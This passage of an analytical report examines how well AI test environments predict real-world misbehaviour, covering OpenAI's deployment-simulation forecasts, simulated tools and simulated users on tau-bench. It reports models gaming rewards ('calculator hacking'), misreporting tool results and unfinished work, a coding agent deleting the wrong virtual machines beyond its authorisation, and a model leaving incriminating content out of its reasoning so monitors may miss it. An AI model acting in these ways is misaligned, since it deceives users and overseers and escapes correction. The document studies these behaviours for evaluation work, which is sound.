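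Drug regulation has a fixed tolerance of this general kind. Under *Guidance for Industry*, a manufacturer shows that two drug products are equivalent by measuring how much of the drug reaches the blood. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the averages should usually lie between 80% and 125%, which is within a factor of 1.25 in either direction. For a misbehaviour rate of 10 per 100,000, this standard would require over a million responses each from the test environment and the real-world record, even if the observed rates were identical.

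A tolerance can also be based on natural variation. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a tolerance of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human annotators typically disagree by more than that. Rates of AI misbehaviour also vary from week to week in production, so there is little point in requiring a sandbox to match one week's rate more closely than the next week's rate does. But natural variation only shows how close a match is reasonable to expect. If production rates vary by a factor of three, a sandbox that is wrong by a factor of three may still be useless for the release decision.

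Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a tolerance should use the smallest difference they have the resources to detect. This is practical for exploratory research but a bad rule for qualification, because a developer who collects less data gets a wider tolerance.

Who sets the tolerance matters for a similar reason. A developer who wants to release a model benefits from a lenient tolerance, so for safety decisions it would be better if somebody else set it. At the very least, the developer should fix it before seeing the results. OpenAI's preregistration tested whether its forecasts were more accurate than two simpler methods, but it did not set a tolerance for them. A forecast could be more accurate than both methods and still be too inaccurate to use.

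Evaluators can also report the tightest tolerance that their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what language models can report about their own computation. For two rates, this is

exp(|ln(r₁/r₂)| + 1.645 × √(1/K₁ + 1/K₂)).

With 40 cases in production and 50 in an equally large sandbox sample, the result is about 1.8. The developer could state that the sandbox matches production within a factor of 1.8 for this behaviour, and anyone relying on the sandbox could judge whether that is close enough for their decision.

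## Replaying logged conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI published *deployment simulation*, a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave after release. Researchers take real conversations with the current model and replace the last response in each with one from the new model. If the conversations are typical of future use, the rate of misbehaviour in the new responses should be close to the rate after release. Williams and colleagues tested this on several GPT-5 models, and one of their checks comes close to a qualification test for an AI test environment.

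### Challenging prompts and live trials

OpenAI's older method uses "challenging prompts", real conversations where earlier models behaved badly. These show how a model performs on hard cases, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment in response to 21% of the challenging prompts, but in only about 0.06% of responses in ordinary use.

A developer can also try the new model on some users before the full release. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for GPT-5.2, reports a deception rate of 1.6% from such a trial. This kind of trial needs no simulation, but any harm the model causes affects real people.

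Also in December 2025, three of the researchers published a forerunner of deployment simulation, called "production evaluations", on OpenAI's alignment blog. The 2026 paper refines the misalignment categories from that post. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in the earlier research, replay could predict whether real rates would rise very significantly, but production conditions were hard to reconstruct faithfully.

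### The five steps

For GPT-5.4, which followed GPT-5.2, the procedure works like this:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. For each one they keep the *prefix*, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next response to each prefix, in an environment that imitates production.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet.
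4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, freeze the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and report how far off the forecast was.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y to mean that model X responds to prefixes from model Y's conversations. In this notation, the forecast for GPT-5.4 comes from 5.4 → 5.2.

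The main difference from testing on challenging prompts is that the conversations are sampled at random. Hard cases turn up only as often as they do in real use, so the measured rate can be used directly as a forecast. The graders are frozen because otherwise nobody could tell whether a difference after release came from the model or from a change in the grading.

### How accurate the forecasts were

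The study tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the other nine are forms of misalignment, such as a model claiming to have finished work it has not done. The conversations came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The main comparison covers 60 forecasts, 20 for each of the last three models. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, after the real data existed.

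Across the 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The correlation is high partly because rates differ so much between categories. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 responses and produced extremist content in 4.6, so any forecast that roughly separates common categories from rare ones will correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 if GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the prediction, without any simulation.

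As a more demanding test, Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. The first predicts a model's real rates from its results on challenging prompts, based on how those results related to real rates for earlier models. The second assumes that every rate will stay the same as under the previous model.

| Comparison | Simulation right or closer | Simpler method right or closer |
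|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, rate changed by at least 1.5 times (three releases) | 12 of 13 | Challenging prompts: 7 of 13 |
| Direction of change, smaller changes (three releases) | 8 of 14 | Challenging prompts: 9 of 14 |
| GPT-5.4 rates, disallowed content | 6 of 9 | Challenging prompts: 3 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4 rates, all categories | 11 of 20 | Previous rates: 9 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 rates, changed by at least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 | Previous rates: 3 of 11 |
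| GPT-5.4 rates, smaller changes | 3 of 9 | Previous rates: 6 of 9 |

The top row is the best result for simulation. Its one miss was disallowed sexual content in GPT-5.2, where simulation predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were in the extremism category. No model had failed any of those prompts, so they predicted a tie each time, which counted as wrong. Without these three cases, simulation's lead is much smaller, with 9 of 10 correct against 7 of 10 for challenging prompts.

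The 12 of 13 (92%) also covers only disallowed content and only the larger changes. With the misalignment categories included, simulation got the direction of the larger changes right 84% of the time. The key points of The Decoder's news report *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* give 92% as the share of error trends predicted correctly, without mentioning either restriction.

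Simulation showed no overall gain over assuming that nothing changes. Williams and colleagues calculated how much better or worse simulation scored in each category and averaged the differences. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other, so they flipped the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counted how often the average was at least as favourable to simulation as the actual average. This happened in 66% of combinations (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence of an advantage.

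A few common behaviours decided this result. The simulation lost about 1.6 times as much from its poor forecasts for fabricated facts and "calculator hacking" (misusing the browser as a calculator) as it gained from its excellent forecast for lying about tools.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than the "nothing changes" forecast where rates had changed a lot, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about. But splitting the categories this way overstates the simulation's advantage. The error of that forecast is, by definition, the size of the change, so selecting categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 selects the ones where the forecast was off by at least that much, and leaves out the ones where it did well. Before the release, nobody knows which categories will change that much.

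Simulation can sometimes warn of an increase, which a forecast of no change can never do. However, five of its 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the dangerous direction.

### Registered, revised and corrected

Researchers *preregister* a study by publicly filing their predictions and tests before seeing the results, so they can't adjust either to fit them. Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 forecasts, but the version they report differs from the one they first filed.

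They submitted the first version on 6 March 2026 and say this was before GPT-5.4 was released. However, the GPT-5.4 system card is dated 5 March, and the measurement period, which was due to begin seven days after release, began on 12 March. Both dates suggest a release on 5 March. A time-zone difference may explain the discrepancy, which hardly matters because none of the conversations used for checking had taken place when the first version was submitted.

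After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so they made these forecasts without knowing the results, but too late to inform the decision to release the model. They kept the same categories, measurement period and statistical tests.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. They had miscalculated the challenging-prompts forecasts, and correcting this made that method stronger. They had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the "nothing changes" forecast look much worse than it was.

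| Version | Simulation against previous rates | Simulation against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, first forecasts | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, revised without seeing outcomes | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The last figure falls just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With nine categories there are 512 ways to flip the signs, and 24 of them gave an average at least as favourable to simulation as the one observed. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, because they made the final corrections after seeing the data. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions, especially as both corrections made the results less favourable to their own method. OpenAI's shorter summary calls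 the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered and does not mention the revision.

The more realistic simulation did not improve every forecast. For harassment, the estimate in the March system card was about 47 per 100,000 responses, the April forecast was 36.5, and the real rate was 63.4.

### Replaying a model on its own conversations

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from production, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. They then compared three rates in pairs:

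| Rates compared | What differs | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 → 5.4 and GPT-5.4 in production | The environment | Environment fidelity error |
| 5.4 → 5.2 and 5.4 → 5.4 | The source of the prefixes | Prefix fidelity error |
| 5.4 → 5.2 and GPT-5.4 in production | Both | Full forecast error |

Suppose, ignoring the random variation that affects every comparison, that a behaviour occurs in 30 of every 100,000 real responses, in 10 when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, and in 15 when it replays GPT-5.2's. The environment lowers the estimated rate by a factor of three, and using GPT-5.2's conversations raises it by a factor of 1.5. These errors partly cancel, so the full forecast, made from GPT-5.2's conversations, is too low by only a factor of two. A developer who checked only that forecast would think the environment was more accurate than it is.

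In the real data, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. The worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, but with a perfect environment the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was their software for running the model, which differed from the software used in production. They have since fixed it. Tools that depend on changing files and web pages are a harder problem.

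They found this surprising, and it is fairly good news for the method, because engineers can repair an environment before a release but can't know what people will ask a model that does not exist yet.

*Same-model replay*, the comparison in the top row, is the closest existing counterpart to a flight simulator's qualification test. It follows the same logic, holding the model and its situations fixed so that any difference beyond chance comes from the environment. This parallel is an interpretation, since Williams and colleagues do not compare the replay with aviation and use it only to find the source of their errors.

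Unlike the driver program in the aviation test, the replayed model can do something new, so this is a closed-loop test that lasts for one response. The test also works only for a model that has already been in use. Before GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI could have checked the environment only with GPT-5.2 and hoped that the result would carry over to GPT-5.4.

In the published figures, an environment's error for one model is a rather unreliable guide to its error for the next. Correcting for the earlier error does help with harassment. The simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 per 100,000 against a real rate of 56, so it was too low by a factor of about 1.5. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same factor raises it from 36.5 to 54, much closer to the real 63.4. But across the nine disallowed-content categories for which both figures are available, this correction improves four forecasts, worsens four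 and leaves one unchanged. The average error falls only from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4.

OpenAI now publishes same-model replay results as a quality check. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the simulated and real rates for GPT-5.5 differ by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. A graph shows each category's error beside a shaded band that would contain about 90% of errors if the simulation were perfect and errors arose only by chance. The band reaches a factor of about 2.1 with 10 simulated and 10 real cases, and about 1.3 with 100 of each.

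Most of the disallowed-content errors are consistent with chance, but several of the misalignment errors are not. This graph resembles a page from a Qualification Test Guide, but it has no tolerance. Its band shows only which errors chance could explain.

### One failed forecast and one successful one

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. A user might ask a question that calls for a web search and a little arithmetic. The model uses its browser tool to do the arithmetic, then writes its response as though it had looked something up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the developer wanted. Calculator hacking was the most common kind of misalignment in the GPT-5.1 data.

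The simulation predicted a calculator-hacking rate of 1.7 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, down from a real rate of 11.0 under GPT-5.2. The real rate for GPT-5.4 was 35.2. The prediction was too low by a factor of about 21, whereas assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given an estimate too low by a factor of about 3.

Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to the simulated environment. They do not identify the exact fault, but it could lie in the browser tool, since calculator hacking requires one that will do arithmetic. If the simulated browser were missing, broken or described differently in the model's instructions, the model would have less opportunity to misuse it and would look better behaved in simulation than it is.

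The old conversations are unlikely to be the cause. When Sheahan and Carroll replayed WildChat with GPT-5.1, calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to its real-world rate, although those chats date from long before anyone had observed the behaviour. The behaviour therefore comes from the new model and requires only a suitable question and a working tool. Replay can thus reveal a fault that no logged response contains.

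The simulation's forecast was much more accurate for lying about tools, where the model misreports what a tool returned or invents a result. GPT-5.2 did this in 65 of every 100,000 real responses. The simulation forecast a rate of 198 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 207, an error of about 4%. The "nothing changes" forecast was too low by a factor of 3.2. With a forecast like the simulation's before release, a developer could look for the cause of the increase or delay the launch.

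The figure of 198 comes from the April revision, however, so it was not available when OpenAI released the model. A single close match could also be partly luck, since environment and prefix errors can cancel. Both behaviours involve tools, yet one forecast was nearly perfect and the other was the worst of all. An evaluator could not have told from the category names which forecast to trust, and would have needed a same-model check for each.

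### What a single response leaves out

The replay ends after the new model responds once, so the user never reacts to that response, even if it includes a long series of tool calls.

In replay, the new model also responds to conversations containing the older model's earlier responses instead of its own. Suppose the new model makes a false claim in 1% of responses after an honest one, but in 50% of responses after a false one, because it defends what it said. In its own conversations, about 2% of its responses will be false in the long run. If it is replayed on conversations with an older model that made false claims in only 0.2% of responses, almost every prefix ends with an honest response, so the new model's rate is only 1.1%. The forecast is too low by a factor of about 1.8, even with a perfect environment.

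Same-model replay would not reveal this problem, because the prefixes would contain the new model's own false claims and the rate would be correct. The problem would appear as prefix fidelity error. The largest such error for GPT-5.4 was about 2.5, so effects like this one were limited, at least between two similar models. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues also found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, though they give no figures.

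Some harms develop over many messages. A chatbot may encourage a lonely person to depend on it a little more each day without any single response looking alarming. The forecast rate for this category, emotional reliance, was 10.6 per 100,000, and the real rate was 32.1. It is unclear from the published figures whether the single-response limit contributed to the error. OpenAI tests emotional reliance, self-harm and mental health separately, in long conversations with simulated users, and says that some problems may emerge only in long conversations. The simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so these tests do not measure real-world rates.

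Conversations also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared the week-to-week variation in misbehaviour rates under one model with the change in those rates from one model to the next. The weekly variation was larger for a typical category, but the change between models was larger for the categories that varied most. The researchers had drawn prefixes from long periods and now think the most recent conversations may work better. However, OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

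Replay is also no use for very rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Old conversations also won't contain requests to use a tool that the new model has but its predecessor lacked.

### Use in later system cards

OpenAI first tried replay before a release with GPT-5.4, to check for signs that the model had become worse. It concluded from the results that "very significant increases" in disallowed or misaligned behaviour were unlikely. But later measurements showed that the rates of lying about tools and calculator hacking had both roughly tripled since GPT-5.2, and the rate of extremist content had risen about fivefold. All three remained uncommon, at about 0.2% of responses or less, and OpenAI may have had larger or more harmful changes in mind. The system card gives no number for "very significant", so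 it is unclear whether the forecast failed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes the method as "still experimental". When GPT-5.4 replayed its own conversations, it behaved differently than it had originally, and OpenAI acknowledged that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI also suspected that removing personal details from the conversations was causing false alarms for fabricated facts, possibly more for one model than for the other. The card was the first to include replays of coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, with another model imitating some of the tools.

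By July, OpenAI treated replay as an established part of its safety report. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, misrepresent its work about 30% less often, and produce about the same amount of disallowed content overall. It compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that any error the environment introduced into both would cancel out.

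OpenAI reported a change as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 10% of the time. It did not correct for the number of categories tested, so with 20 categories, up to two would pass this test on average even if nothing had changed.

The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking. This result is less reassuring because the same method missed most of the calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. The environment has changed since then, but a count of zero is informative only if the new environment has reproduced calculator hacking in a model known to do it.

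OpenAI also could not complete the fifth step for GPT-5.5. It had changed the simulation so much since April that comparing the old forecasts with the real rates would have been unfair, and it promised to make such checks possible in future. The repairs were probably worthwhile, but a forecast loses much of its value if nobody can check it afterwards. Aviation avoids this problem by keeping the original recordings and test results with the simulator. An AI developer could similarly keep the old simulation and its graders until it has checked the forecasts made with them.

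OpenAI partly checked this method for coding agents. Replays of staff sessions suggested that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking or uploading sensitive files to unapproved services, would be more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use of the model, it saw increases of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it deleted work on three others.

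Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards in detail, welcomed the change of emphasis. In *GPT-5.6* (written as thezvi), he argues that rates in real traffic are more useful than results on challenging prompts, because it matters little whether someone can trick a model into hateful statements as long as such statements are rare in practice. This is reasonable for hateful statements, where one more does limited damage, but it would be a poor argument for help with a biological weapon, where a single success could be catastrophic. OpenAI still uses adversarial tests for rare and severe harms.

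In September, OpenAI again used simulation, based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the simulation produced about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing two models in one environment is more reliable than forecasting an absolute rate, because many of the environment's faults affect both models. But the card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the graders rely on that reasoning, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5.6, some of the apparent improvement could come from misbehaviour that they no longer detect.

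## Checking simulated tools and simulated users against real ones

When an agent under test looks up an order for a customer, the order system and the customer are often both simulated. Developers simulate tools because real ones can do damage, and users because people are slow and expensive. The simulator is often a language model. A *tool simulator* generates results in place of real tools, and a *user simulator* stands in for the human.

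### Why recorded tool results run out

The simplest fake tool is a table of recorded calls and their results. If the new agent makes the same calls in the same order as the logged agent, the results should be right. But if the logged agent searched one folder for "refund" and the new agent searches the whole project for "refunds", the table has no entry for the new search. Even a call that is in the table may need a different result. For example, if the new agent edited a different file before running the project's tests, the recorded test results are for a different version of the code.

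An agent can soon make a call that matches no usable recording. If each call has a 95% chance of a match, the agent has a 36% chance of making 20 calls without a miss and a 0.6% chance of making 100.

*Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) describes a less strict table. A language model writes the results in advance, and a matching program also accepts calls that mean the same as a stored one. For any other call, the tool returns a default reply that ignores the context. An agent that takes a valid approach nobody planned for will therefore keep getting default replies, and the test may count the attempt as a failure.

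The live tools would have a result for every call, but an unreleased model could do real damage with them.

### OpenAI's tool simulator

Williams and colleagues had a language model write the tool results instead, building on ToolEmu, a 2024 system by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues. They used the roughly 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff mentioned earlier, and gave the simulator four aids:

- The original session. If the new agent repeats a logged call, the simulator can return the logged result, and for a similar call it can adapt one. It can also reproduce failures such as a lost connection. This aid becomes less useful as the new agent moves away from the old one's path.
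- The project's code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator can run commands there and return the real output, unless they need the network or something else outside the container.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, which shows what each tool's output usually looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

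The container reduces guesswork the most, because a command run on the right code produces real output. Read-only access helps less, because the simulator still has to make up what happens when the agent tries to post a message, and a web page may have changed since the original session.

To test the result, Williams and colleagues showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the opening of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The simulated ending's *win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picked it, so 50% means the judge did no better than guessing. With all four aids, the win rate rose from 11.6% to 49.5%. Each aid they tested separately helped, and the benefits appeared to add up.

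This is an impressive improvement, but the final figure depends on the judge. Over eight rounds, AI agents rewrote the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the judge better at detecting it. That is a tougher test than using a fixed judge, but the simulator may have learned to avoid what this judge notices, and a new judge might find other clues. The simulator and the judge were also both GPT-5.4, so they could miss the same flaws.

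Different models also acted in the two endings, GPT-5.4 in the real sessions and GPT-5.5 in the simulated ones. The judge could in principle have used differences in the models' style as well as errors in the tool results, but it still failed to tell the endings apart.

For forecasting, same-model replay is more direct evidence. When GPT-5.4 was rerun from the openings of its own staff sessions with simulated tools, the rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in real use. Williams and colleagues show this in a chart but set no tolerance for the difference. The result suggests the simulator is good enough to estimate these rates in this setting. Coding is a difficult setting in some ways, since sessions are long and tools change files, but a developer can copy the whole project into a container. A bank can't as easily copy the payment networks and other companies' systems that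 its agent depends on.

### Replies that look right when the state is wrong

A tool call returns a reply, which the agent sees, and may also change stored data, which the agent may not see until later. Suppose a simulator returns a reply saying that a refund has gone through but leaves the customer's balance unchanged. The agent checks the balance, finds no refund and issues another. The evaluator then records a double refund that the test environment caused.

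*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models make such errors, using an open-loop test of single steps. It took 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing investment funds. For each call, a model received the data stored beforehand, the call and the tool's code, and had to predict the reply and every change to the data. The benchmark then compared the prediction with the result of running the code.

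They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the range from the worst model to the best:

| Changes the call should make | Stored data exactly right | Reply exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99–100% | 66–84% |
| 1 or 2 | 22–50% | 10–96% |
| 3 to 6 | 8.5–17.5% | 12.5–81.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% | 8–74% |

The models were almost always right when nothing should change, but when something should, they got the complete result right in only 10% to 23% of cases. Letting them reason before answering raised this to between 19% and 25%. Newer models may do better.

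The number of changes is only a rough guide to difficulty. Some calls with many changes are easy because they repeat one pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive calendar dates. Calls that change several unrelated fields are harder. In a larger set with 100 cases for each number of changes, the models got 53% to 81% right when there was one change and 1% to 6% when there were five.

In one example, a user enters a one-time password and the software must update five fields. Six of the seven models gave exactly the right reply, but none got all five fields right. One model found every field but set the verification time about 34 seconds too late, which the benchmark counted as a failure.

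This kind of scoring is too strict for qualifying a sandbox, where a slightly wrong timestamp seldom matters, but the strictness doesn't explain most of the errors. For the six models with published figures, only 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes involved a value that depends on the moment of execution. More seriously, four models rejected valid wildlife records for reasons that were not in the code, and three of them claimed that ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 were invalid.

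The wrong data often came with a correct reply. For four of the models, this happened in at least half the failures on calls with three or more changes. A judge who reads only the transcript would miss these errors. EnvSimBench is therefore a reason to be careful with OpenAI's 49.5%. The two results don't conflict, though, because the models in EnvSimBench had to work out the effect of the code without running it, while OpenAI's simulator could run it.

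Models do much better in some simpler worlds. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which trained models predicted the next state with about 99% accuracy in structured text environments such as ALFWorld, a game of household tasks. Even that accuracy may be too low for long sessions. If errors are independent, a model that is 99% accurate at each step has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. EnvSimBench does not measure how errors accumulate, because it supplies the correct data again before each prediction.

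### Writing the simulated tool as a program

A language model can also write a program that imitates the tool and keeps track of its data, instead of inventing each result as it goes. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used this method for personal applications such as Instagram and the workplace app Lark, which are hard to use in a public test because they need somebody's account.

Wang and colleagues opened test accounts on the real services and wrote valid calls for each tool. A language model altered these calls to make invalid ones, for example by leaving out a required field or combining contradictory options. The researchers ran the calls on the real services and recorded the responses. A language model then used these recordings to write Python code for each simulated tool, including its error messages.

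This method is closer to a flight test than a deployment log is, because the experimenters choose the inputs and can include mistakes that no logged agent made. It also resembles how engineers fit an aerodynamic model to flight recordings. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting predictions as highly accurate.

The program could also pass while being right only about the recorded calls. An evaluator should hold back some real calls, preferably sequences of several calls that change the data, and use them only for the final check. Real services change too, so a program that matched Instagram in June may not match it in December.

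### Replacing the simulated customer with people

To check simulated users, the evaluator has to compare groups of them with groups of real people. Two real customers with the same problem will write different messages, so there is no single right answer that the evaluator could get by running code.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison on tau-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. A language model normally plays the customer, but they had 451 people in the United States do it on all 165 tasks, with three people per task. They also ran 31 user simulators on the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so differences in the results came from the users or from chance.

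Each participant received written instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, chatted with the agent and then filled in a survey. The simulated users behaved differently in several ways. These are the figures for GPT-4o:

| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
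| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The last column applies the formula that Zhou and colleagues use to compare a simulator's value s with the human value h:

100 × 2 min(s, h) / (s + h).

A perfect match scores 100. The score is 67 if one value is twice the other and 50 if it is three times the other.

They combine many such scores into the *User-Sim Index*:

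(D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + E) / 6.

The four D terms cover the user's style and how the user gives information, asks for or expresses clarity, and reacts to errors. ECE, the *expected calibration error*, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people, across groups of tasks of similar difficulty. E measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

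The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Zhou and colleagues also compared groups of people with one another and got a score of 92.7, which is a sensible benchmark because a simulator doesn't need to resemble people more closely than they resemble each other. More capable models were not necessarily better simulators. The four models trained specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, probably because they followed the tasks' detailed instructions poorly.

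If the index were used as a pass mark, a good score in one area could make up for a bad one in another, which the FAA's tolerances don't allow. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 87.6 for its reactions to errors but only 45.1 for style, compared with 87.4 for people. The formula can also exaggerate tiny differences. In a smaller experiment, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and one simulator never did, which gives a match of zero. Zhou and colleagues call the index a summary and recommend reporting its components separately.

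### Easier customers and kinder ratings

Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent's job easier than people did. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulator with the highest success rate therefore understated the agent's failure rate by a factor of 1.6, giving 22.2% instead of 36.4%.

One reason is that simulated customers volunteer more information. In a task about returning an air purifier, the human customer wrote short fragments and gave details only when the agent asked, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the details in complete sentences and finished in three. When the agent opened the wrong reservation, people bluntly repeated themselves, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else.

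The true gap could be larger. The participants were playing a part and had no trip or refund at stake. A language model also screened their conversations and discarded those in which it rated the person's role-play as poor. One of the researchers checked 51 of its decisions and found that it had wrongly rejected 6 of 40 good conversations. If it tended to reject conversations with terse or confused people, the remaining participants would be easier to serve than real customers.

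Simulated users also rated the agent too generously. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations that people had rated. On average, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall rating was too high by 18%. It also gave higher ratings than people did for willingness to use the agent again. It rated only task completion slightly lower than people did.

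Tau-bench itself doesn't use these ratings. It automatically awards 1 if the database ends up in the expected state and the agent has given the customer the required information, and 0 otherwise. This reward agreed poorly with the participants' own view of whether the agent had succeeded:

- When the reward was 0, participants still thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of cases.
- When the reward was 1, they thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of cases.
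- The overall association, on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), was 0.168.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reward misses much of what users care about. That seems right for qualities such as efficiency, but participants' judgements of task success are not always more accurate than the reward. A customer may believe an agent that wrongly reports success, or be unhappy with one that correctly refuses a request the airline's rules forbid. Other researchers have also found faults in tau-bench's tasks and scoring, which may explain some of the disagreement. An evaluator therefore needs both the reward and the participants' judgements.

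### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

Telling the simulator how people behave had mixed results in a small experiment by Zhou and colleagues. They prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The User-Sim Index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29. They tested only one prompt, so a better one might work.

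*RealUserSim* reports the same tendency of models to exaggerate handwritten behavioural instructions. To counter this, it bases simulated users on 7,275 profiles extracted from real WildChat conversations. This is a promising use of logs, though people chatting with a free general assistant may not behave like customers with a complaint.

Researchers can also compare simulated users with real customers who are not playing a part. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2026) used recorded clicks from online shopping. Even after training on such data, a small model predicted the customer's next action correctly only 17.26% of the time. Some of this error is expected, because a second real customer would also often click on something else. For a test environment, predicting each click matters less than whether simulated customers as a group search, hesitate and give up about as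 often as real ones.

### Which users the simulator resembles

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), another tau-bench study, shows that how well simulated users match real ones also depends on which people they are meant to represent. The researchers recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each participant did four of 18 shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

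Seshadri and colleagues first varied only the model playing the customer, on all 115 shopping tasks. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore report an improvement of almost 9 points without changing the agent.

They then compared simulated users with people at six levels of difficulty, spaced evenly from 0% to 100% by the agent's success rate with simulated users. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and only 39.0% with Americans. The gap averaged 15.1 percentage points across the levels, but the overall success rates, 50% with simulated users and 45.2% with Americans, differed by less than 5 points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled.

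The finding about the hardest tasks is less secure than it looks, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs. The hardest group contains tasks that failed all five, which a task with a true success rate of 20% will do about a third of the time. Some of these tasks would probably have looked easier in new simulated runs. The same effect can't readily explain the gap on the moderate tasks. Their simulated success rate was already slightly below the average for all shopping tasks, so new runs would be more likely to raise it than lower it, which would widen the gap.

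The simulator also matched some groups better than others. These figures are for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Group | Average gap from simulated users, in points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
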